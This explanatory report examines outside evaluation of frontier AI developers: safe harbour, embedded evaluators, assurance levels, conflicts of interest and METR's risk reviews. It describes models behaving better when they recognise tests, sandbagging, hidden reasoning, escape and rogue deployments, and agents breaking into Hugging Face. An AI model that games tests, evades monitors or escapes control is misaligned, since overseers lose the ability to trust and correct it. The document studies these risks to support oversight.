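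In 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable and Mythos disclosed that the company would identify requests about developing frontier AI models and limit how well the model answered them, without telling the user. After what Willison (2026) describes as a huge outcry, Anthropic told Wired that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the restriction visible. Under the original plan, an outside researcher could have measured deliberately weakened answers and reported them as the model's best. People could object only because Anthropic had put the plan in a public document.

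### When a model recognises a test

Even if every user gets the same model, the model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to say which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which means that, given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

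There is some evidence that models act differently when they recognise a test. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from one set of automated tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some cases, so its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on believing it was being tested. People who have access only to the product can't run this experiment, because it requires altering the model's internal activity.

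Models were still recognizing tests in 2026. Apollo Research, which had early access to Claude Opus 4.6, declined to give a formal assessment of the model because it so often said it was being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

Testers mostly learn that a model has recognised a test when it says so in its chain of thought, and they may not be able to rely on that for much longer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* reports that OpenAI disclosed a notable decline in how well GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can be monitored. A model that never mentions a test may have failed to recognise it, or may have recognised it without writing that down.

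The 3,000 clean trials are therefore evidence about real use only if the model can't distinguish it from a test. Outside testers can make their requests look like ordinary work, which is fairly easy for questions about medicine or politics. It is much harder for the behaviour developers worry about most, such as a model copying its own weights to another computer, because the opportunity rarely arises in normal use and an obvious one looks like a test.

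### Permission to test

Developers' terms of service also tend to forbid testing from ordinary accounts with requests that look real. Companies understandably ban people from trying to obtain dangerous answers, but the ban covers researchers as well as criminals. Researchers also fear lawsuits, and Longpre and colleagues report that companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

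Fear of these penalties affects which flaws the public hears about. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who study milder problems to avoid trouble, or share their findings only with close contacts. Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but those who know someone at the company seem more likely to get in. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

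Longpre and colleagues propose that developers offer a "safe harbour" with two parts. The legal part is a promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. The technical part protects these researchers' accounts from suspension. Because a criminal could claim to be a researcher, they suggest that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies, or at least give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

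Existing legal protections mostly cover security research. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, CyberScoop reports. Harley Geiger, a hacking policy specialist, said at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) that getting a chatbot to produce discriminatory or harmful answers may not count as security research. He argued that the law should cover such flaws explicitly.

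Companies have since adopted parts of the safe harbour idea. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all pay outsiders who report safety flaws, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. A bounty is useful but narrower than a general safe harbour, because it only gives people permission to look for the flaws a company has asked about.

By January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, had launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that any organisation can adopt (SiliconANGLE, 2026). An organisation that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to sue or report good-faith researchers, even if they bypass its technical protections. It also exempts their work from terms of service that would restrict it, and offers to vouch for them if somebody else sues.

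This covers most of the legal half of the 2024 proposal but less of the technical half, because the statement doesn't explicitly protect accounts from suspension or involve an outside body in deciding who qualifies. The statement applies only to research reported to the company, and doesn't mention a right to publish the results. It also binds only the organisation that adopts it, so someone who tests a closed model through another company's product may need permission from both.

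## On what terms do outside evaluators work inside a closed developer?

A safe harbour protects people who test a product from outside. An evaluator that wants to see unreleased models or internal records needs the developer's permission, and the developer sets the conditions. These conditions became noticeably more generous during 2026, especially at Anthropic, but developers still choose their evaluators and can remove evidence from what they publish.

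### Three kinds of access

Pre-release testing is the oldest arrangement. The developer lets an evaluator use a model shortly before launch, usually through a programming interface. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, test models this way. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* credits them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Some developers have also shown government institutes chains of thought and internal documents, but most evaluators still had only black-box access at the end of 2025.

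Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model comes too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did it much earlier in development, so no test of a finished product could have caught them. Much of the risk also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover all internal use. This conclusion seems right, though Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator and so has an interest in reaching it.

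In the second arrangement, an evaluator checks whether the evidence supports a developer's risk report. METR did this for a pilot report that Anthropic produced in 2025. METR says the evidence included test results, observations of released models, information about safeguards, and trials on "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a flaw. METR has since reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and parts of its later risk reports.

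This kind of review is good at catching weak reasoning. For example, METR (2026) examined whether a survey in Anthropic's February risk report had a large enough sample and precise enough questions to support what the company concluded from it. The review is worse at catching a developer that leaves out the worst evidence. METR said after the 2025 review that METR's own practices wouldn't be robust to a developer trying to game them.

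The third arrangement is embedded evaluation, in which the evaluator's staff work inside the company. In a small early example, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, according to METR's list of its work. Longer placements are more ambitious. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees. Of the three arrangements, only this one gives an outsider much chance of checking a commitment about process.

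### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report that they found no problems, even if one checked far more than the other. *Frontier AI Auditing* (lead author Miles Brundage) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an auditor has checked and how much it has taken on trust.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What it could detect | What it could miss |
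|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal information | Obvious dangerous abilities; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs; safety documents; staff in several departments | Sloppiness; favourable tests picked out from bad ones | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
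| AAL-3 | Several years | All models in full; any system, process or decision | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new ways of cheating |

Suppose a developer promises to run a certain biology test before every release. An AAL-1 auditor could read the developer's account of the test and run one of its own. An AAL-2 auditor could repeat the developer's test and look up who approved the release. An AAL-3 auditor would watch the company make the release decision. An AAL-4 auditor would also have hardware records showing that the company released the same model it tested.

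The levels also reflect how much of the company an audit covers. An auditor who assesses a flagship product correctly can still misjudge the company, which may also have a riskier internal model with fewer restrictions. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error. It is a particular danger at AAL-1, where the auditor usually examines a single system.

Brundage and his co-authors put AAL-1 audits at roughly $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 at $1 million or more, and the top two levels at several million dollars a year, though they stress that these estimates are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the highest level of existing practice, with METR's 2025 review of Anthropic among the first examples. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4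 by late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

METR's more recent work at Anthropic is probably closer to AAL-2, since it has lasted for months and involves internal systems and staff. It falls short of AAL-3, which would let the auditor examine anything, because Anthropic withholds some information. OpenAI's pilots are harder to place because they offer deep access to narrow areas. At AAL-2, auditors still assume that the company isn't deceiving them and that the parts they sample are typical. So current arrangements can do a lot to expose honest mistakes, but they aren't designed to catch a company determined to deceive its auditors.

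### Anthropic's three tiers

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Six days later the company announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic promised access comparable to an employee's but said the details were still being worked out.

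A more developed agreement followed on 15 October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic is also encouraging its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks.

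The comparison with bank supervision makes the arrangement look somewhat better than it is. Anthropic invited METR and presumably could end the agreement, whereas a bank can't choose its regulator or ask it to leave.

Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the third get employee-like access and similar publication rights. METR is so far the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider moving SecureBio up after that review.

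### What OpenAI promised and what it signed

Sam Altman responded to Amodei's essay the same day by pledging that OpenAI would give outside evaluators similar access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI presents the assessments as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed in September.

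Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. Apollo is investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it looks bad.

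METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models and selected tests, documents and transcripts for six weeks from early December. Transluce can ask for more, and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

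Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, has a rather different job. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce likewise says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

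The assessors differ most clearly in their contact with staff. Apollo can hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, and if anyone else approaches its team, the team has to bring OpenAI in first. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Head Topics, that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

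That defence is fair for a pilot, but weaker for one that follows a specific public pledge. Apollo's position also seems to have worsened since the announcement. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." If so, Apollo may be unable to answer the questions it came to investigate.

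Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, which commits them to independent evaluation, but none appears to have announced an embedded team. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* notes that Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic worked closely with METR on an earlier report about AI systems inside developers. xAI was not part of that study.

### Who controls the report

The right to publish is worth little if the developer can remove anything embarrassing, and even a narrow right of redaction can cover the most important evidence. The agreements of 2026 treat this in quite different ways:

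| Arrangement | What the developer can restrict | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | Only a broad summary is public, with sensitive information removed | Nothing independently about redactions |
| Anthropic's first tier | Publication needs approval | No right announced |
| Anthropic's second and third tiers | Narrowly defined redactions | It can challenge them publicly |
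| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | It can explain how this affects its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | It can say if this meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The July to August pilot had the most restrictive terms of any in which outsiders published their own account. According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood, another safety nonprofit, had agreed to publish only a summary. They also couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, so readers couldn't tell whether anything important was missing. Both groups said they expected more transparency in future, and the later contracts provide it.

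Under an unusual rule in OpenAI's November terms, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee might be mistaken or passing on gossip. But if an employee says that managers skipped a safety review, and no document records this, OpenAI could keep the allegation out of the report by declining to confirm it.

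Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models, which include the kind involved in the attack on Hugging Face. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than giving them only to executives, but the committee is still part of the organisation that Transluce is assessing.

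Anthropic's stated terms look considerably better, though they may vary between projects. The October announcement describes narrow redactions, but METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information for the assessment of AI-assisted research that METR published in November. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The eleven-week project began before the October announcement, so an older agreement may have applied. The terms stated in a given assessment are a safer guide than the developer's general description.

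Developers have legitimate concerns about leaks. An evaluator who has worked inside one company may later work with or for a rival, and evaluators are attractive targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they got no sensitive information but considered both incidents near-misses. Locked-down laptops, on-site work and cooling-off periods before an evaluator joins a competitor address these concerns without altering the findings, so redaction should be the last resort.

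In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who has led research at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raises a deeper objection to relying on an evaluator's verdict. There are no settled methods, she points out, for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A financial auditor can say that accounts meet a standard because a standard exists. Without one, two competent evaluators could see the same evidence and disagree, and the rest of the field can't develop a standard if the evidence stays private. METR says much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, which is the sort of evidence other experts would want to examine.

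### Who pays, and what else they sell

On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. The letter's minimum conditions were that AI companies not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that the evaluator not accept payment that depends on its findings.

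Accenture probably fails the condition about other business. In December 2025 it and Anthropic set up a joint business group to bring Claude to large organisations, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use it. An evaluation that damaged Claude's reputation could hurt Accenture's sales. Anthropic argues that this work makes Accenture better qualified, because its knowledge of how businesses use AI will inform its evaluations. That may be true, but Accenture still has a conflict of interest.

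Anthropic is also paying for the work. It defends this as a temporary measure, justified by the "importance and urgency" of starting, and says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It adds that the partnership isn't exclusive, so Accenture's opinion won't be the only one. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

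Whether Accenture depends on Anthropic is partly a question of scale. If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, that would be about $200 million a year, roughly 0.3 per cent of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose this, but the same money would matter a great deal to Faculty, whose managers will decide how to word an awkward finding.

METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and has offered to do its embedded work at its own expense. Critics still question its independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Many people in AI safety know each other, and some have moved between evaluators and developers, so concern about METR's sympathies is reasonable even if developers don't pay it. But the concern is less persuasive because METR's reviews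 of Anthropic have not all been favorable.

METR does accept non-monetary support, and has said that Anthropic, OpenAI and others provided non-public access and computing credits for its research. Similarly, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and workspace. Free use of a model costs the developer little and is hard to avoid if the evaluator is to test the model properly. Dependence on access is more serious, because an evaluator that specialises in unreleased models has very little to study if developers stop inviting it, and it knows this when it writes its report.

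The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down. An evaluator that hopes a developer will buy it has a much larger financial interest in pleasing that developer than one that only earns consulting fees.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its OpenAI pilot. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare agreements that developers have usually kept confidential. But the standard gives evaluators no power to get better terms. They could gain some by jointly refusing to work below the minimum, though a developer might then hire a firm that hadn't adopted the standard.

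### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

There is good experimental evidence from another industry that these arrangements affect what auditors report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to have an annual environmental audit. Each factory chose its auditor, paid it directly, and sent the audit report to the regulator.

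The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. The 240 in the control group carried on as before. For the other 233, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also linked auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading complied with the rules. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both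 systems during the same period and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement can't be only because the new system attracted more honest people.

In the earlier example of 200 developers that keep a promise and 200 that break it, auditors who caught only 7 in every 59 violators would give clean reports to about 176 breakers. If they also cleared 190 keepers, a clean report would raise the chance that a developer was a keeper from 50 to only 52 per cent. Cutting the auditors' misses by 80 per cent would leave about 35 breakers with clean reports and raise that chance to 84 per cent. Auditors with the same skills and equipment could produce either result.

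The Gujarat result probably applies best to arrangements like Accenture's, in which the developer both picks and pays the evaluator. Its implications for METR, which the developer picks but doesn't pay, are less clear. The researchers changed payment, assignment, checking and incentives together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Removing the payment alone might have achieved only a small part of the improvement.

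AI evaluations are also harder to check than smoke measurements. An engineer can measure a chimney's smoke again to see whether the first reading was roughly right, but nobody can repeat a measurement of the risk that a model will deceive its developer. The regulator in Gujarat could punish factories and had enough auditors to assign them at random. Only a few organisations can currently assess a frontier developer, and they can't easily replace one another because they need months to learn how a company works. On the other hand, Gujarat's auditors did cheap, routine work and still misreported a number that someone else could check. Evaluators whose judgements are harder to check have more room to be lenient, perhaps without noticing.

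### Pooled funding and an auditor of auditors

Pooled funding is the simplest proposed reform. Developers, governments or donors would pay into a common fund, which would pay the evaluators. The fund wouldn't have to be large. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI each needed an AAL-3 audit costing $5 million a year, the total would be $25 million, about an eighth of what Anthropic alone expects to spend on the Accenture effort in an average year. The companies could still easily afford the audits if they cost several times more.

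A pool wouldn't help much if developers kept the right to choose who received the money. An independent body could choose the evaluators instead, and appoint them for several years so that they needn't worry about losing access early. The developer might still be allowed to object on limited grounds. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce already lets OpenAI screen individual staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those grounds seem about right, provided that someone else decides whether an objection is genuine.

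*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals such as Enron's. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. At the higher assurance levels, an oversight body would also receive unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself. Someone outside the company could then judge whether the redacted passages were trade secrets or merely embarrassing. The oversight body could also pay a second team to repeat part of an evaluation, which is the nearest equivalent to the return visits in Gujarat.

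Financial auditing is an imperfect model. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that conflicts of interest have persisted since the post-Enron reforms, and auditors can follow every procedure and still miss fraud. An official overseer might also lock in today's methods, few of which are settled, or leave a few accredited evaluators in control of the market. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

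Government money would create a different conflict of interest, since a government that wants its country to win a race in AI may not want to hear that its best company should slow down. Mixed funding and more than one overseer would reduce that problem, though some work would be duplicated. It would be sensible to start with the cheaper parts: publishing every evaluation contract, giving an independent body the unredacted reports, and moving Accenture's fees into a pool with a fixed deadline. A developer could still refuse to admit the evaluators the body assigned, unless a law, an insurer or a large customer required the audit.

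## What have evaluators with inside access found?

METR has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, usually with access to non-public evidence. It has mostly agreed with Anthropic that the risks were low, but has criticised Anthropic's arguments for that conclusion. In November 2026 it reported that AI progress inside the company was accelerating more than Anthropic's public report had suggested. Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

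### Anthropic's early risk reports

In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, though not negligible. Sabotage here meant harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, including a model poisoning its successors' training data or escaping and operating by itself. Its conclusion depended on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complicated tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

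METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) states that Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team and samples of test data, and let it interview key employees. METR also had Anthropic fill in a checklist of assumptions that METR expected its conclusion to depend on. It asked follow-up questions, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers.

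METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was low. Their main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't carry out a complicated plan without leaving signs of it, for example in its written reasoning. METR thought the model could still be doing simpler, "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that it never wrote down.

METR also questioned Anthropic's view that a model would gain little from sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Anthropic reasoned that people use a weak model less, so it gets fewer chances to do harm. METR replied that a misaligned model might sandbag to mislead researchers about how quickly AI was improving, or to wait for a better opportunity.

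METR's review seems to have improved the pilot report. An earlier version of the review listed 23 problems, 6 of them significant. The final version listed 12, 3 of them significant, and Anthropic had fixed some of the others. Anthropic redacted only small parts of the report, mostly technical details about training, and METR thought this was reasonable.

In March 2026, METR reached a similar verdict on the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, but with more reservations. It worried that Anthropic's behavioural tests were less informative than they looked, because the model might have recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests hadn't caught, and suspected there was more. It said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

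METR was considerably more critical in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of the evidence was an internal survey about how people used Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey showed little, because it had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. In addition, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

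A more serious problem was that Anthropic had mainly considered whether AI could fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it, and that this could also be dangerous. METR was right to raise this, since acceleration became the main issue six months later.

METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of what it had since learned from its own tests of Opus 4.6 and from the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

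Anthropic planned to revise the section, so METR published a second review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took the expected changes into account. METR noted that Anthropic's case depended substantially on material the public couldn't see, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. METR recommends reading the original review, which is sensible because a company could otherwise submit a weak argument, fix it after the reviewer objected, and appear to have been careful all along.

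In both March and May, METR relied partly on the public's experience with Opus 4.6. This is good evidence, but it comes too late to affect the decision to release a model, and it does not exist for models that a company uses only internally.

### Four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether the AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that keep running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.

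METR organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that the company would find hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had started those agents itself, so the incident didn't quite match what METR had described, but it makes METR's warning look well judged.

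Evaluators also found weaknesses by attacking the companies' monitoring systems. According to METR's *Updates* page, the METR employee who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems found several novel vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's systems, with similar results. These findings are fairly easy to trust because it is clear whether an attack got past a monitor, and the company can repeat the attack to check.

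It is harder to know how much the study of the four companies left out. A company could withdraw silently until it approved METR's use of its information, so a fifth company could have taken part and left without the public knowing. METR also mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

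METR disclosed all of this itself and says it stands by its conclusions. It also avoided one common restriction, since the companies had no right to approve the final report. But it says it made some choices because its work depends on good relations with the companies. As a result, the report offers little help in deciding which of the four companies to trust.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

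AI companies increasingly use their own models to build better ones. If a new model speeds up research, the next model arrives sooner and may speed up research further, which leaves less time to check each model before the company relies on it. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement, particularly when AI does the work without human involvement.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In February, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 hadn't reached a different threshold, which was about whether a model could do a junior researcher's job. A company could double its pace with models that still need a lot of human help.

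Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers from stealing its models, and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development. As Rodriguez describes them, these are preparations, and crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop training. The date still matters a lot because it is the deadline for these protections.

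Anthropic published its second risk report, covering February to July, on 14 August 2026. A blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), finds that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction than before. Models now did too well on its best tests of research ability for those tests to measure further improvement. Anthropic also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological risks.

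According to Rodriguez, Anthropic told the public in August that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR later made the same calculation with Anthropic's private numbers and got 1.97.

The public statement was therefore literally true. But it would also have been true if progress had sped up by only 10 per cent, and readers could not tell that the figure was almost exactly at the threshold. Anthropic may have had a reasonable motive, since it might not have trusted its estimate enough to publish it to two decimal places. It could still have said "close to 2" while revealing very little to competitors. According to ETV Bharat, METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

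### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It was investigating whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow that progress.

Anthropic gave METR access to test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, records of how efficient its methods had become, staff surveys and internal documents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, according to its summary of this access, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The interviews covered a wide range of topics but excluded some particularly sensitive ones. Anthropic denied a small number of METR's requests for data.

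METR also worked closely with two Anthropic researchers, who it believes know the most at the company about measuring acceleration. They collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. METR probably couldn't have understood so much unfamiliar data in eleven weeks without them. But the people who knew the data best, and could most easily have steered METR towards one interpretation, worked for the company under review.

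METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other people have produced quite different numbers:

| Estimated speed-up | Where it comes from |
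|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 |
| 1.7 times | Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| 1.9 times | METR, with newer unreleased models included |
| 1.4 times | The philosopher Toby Ord's reading of the same scores |
| 12 times | Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity |

METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. As thezvi concedes, someone who looked only at the released models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single large jump and the underlying pace hadn't changed. The newer internal models make this much harder to believe. So even outsiders who tracked public models carefully could have reached the wrong conclusion, because the best evidence was inside the company.

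Ord also thinks part of Mythos's improvement was a single jump, because Anthropic trained it with far more computing power than earlier models, which usually produces a one-off gain. Without that gain, the line shows progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, not on the test scores. He is probably right about METR's reasoning, but his reply doesn't help anyone check it.

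METR repeated the calculation with different statistical methods and different sets of tests and models, and Rodriguez reports that nearly every version gave a figure of around two. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result when he tried to check it with public data, but he ended up convinced. However, Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller if one compares its models with those of other companies. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its competitors had tuned their models more closely to the tests.

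The productivity figure in the table is much less useful. The Indian Express reports that it came from informal Slack polls and interviews, and that staff had reported about half that figure a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR gave the polls very little weight. People answered them quickly, and a researcher who writes code twelve times as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish.

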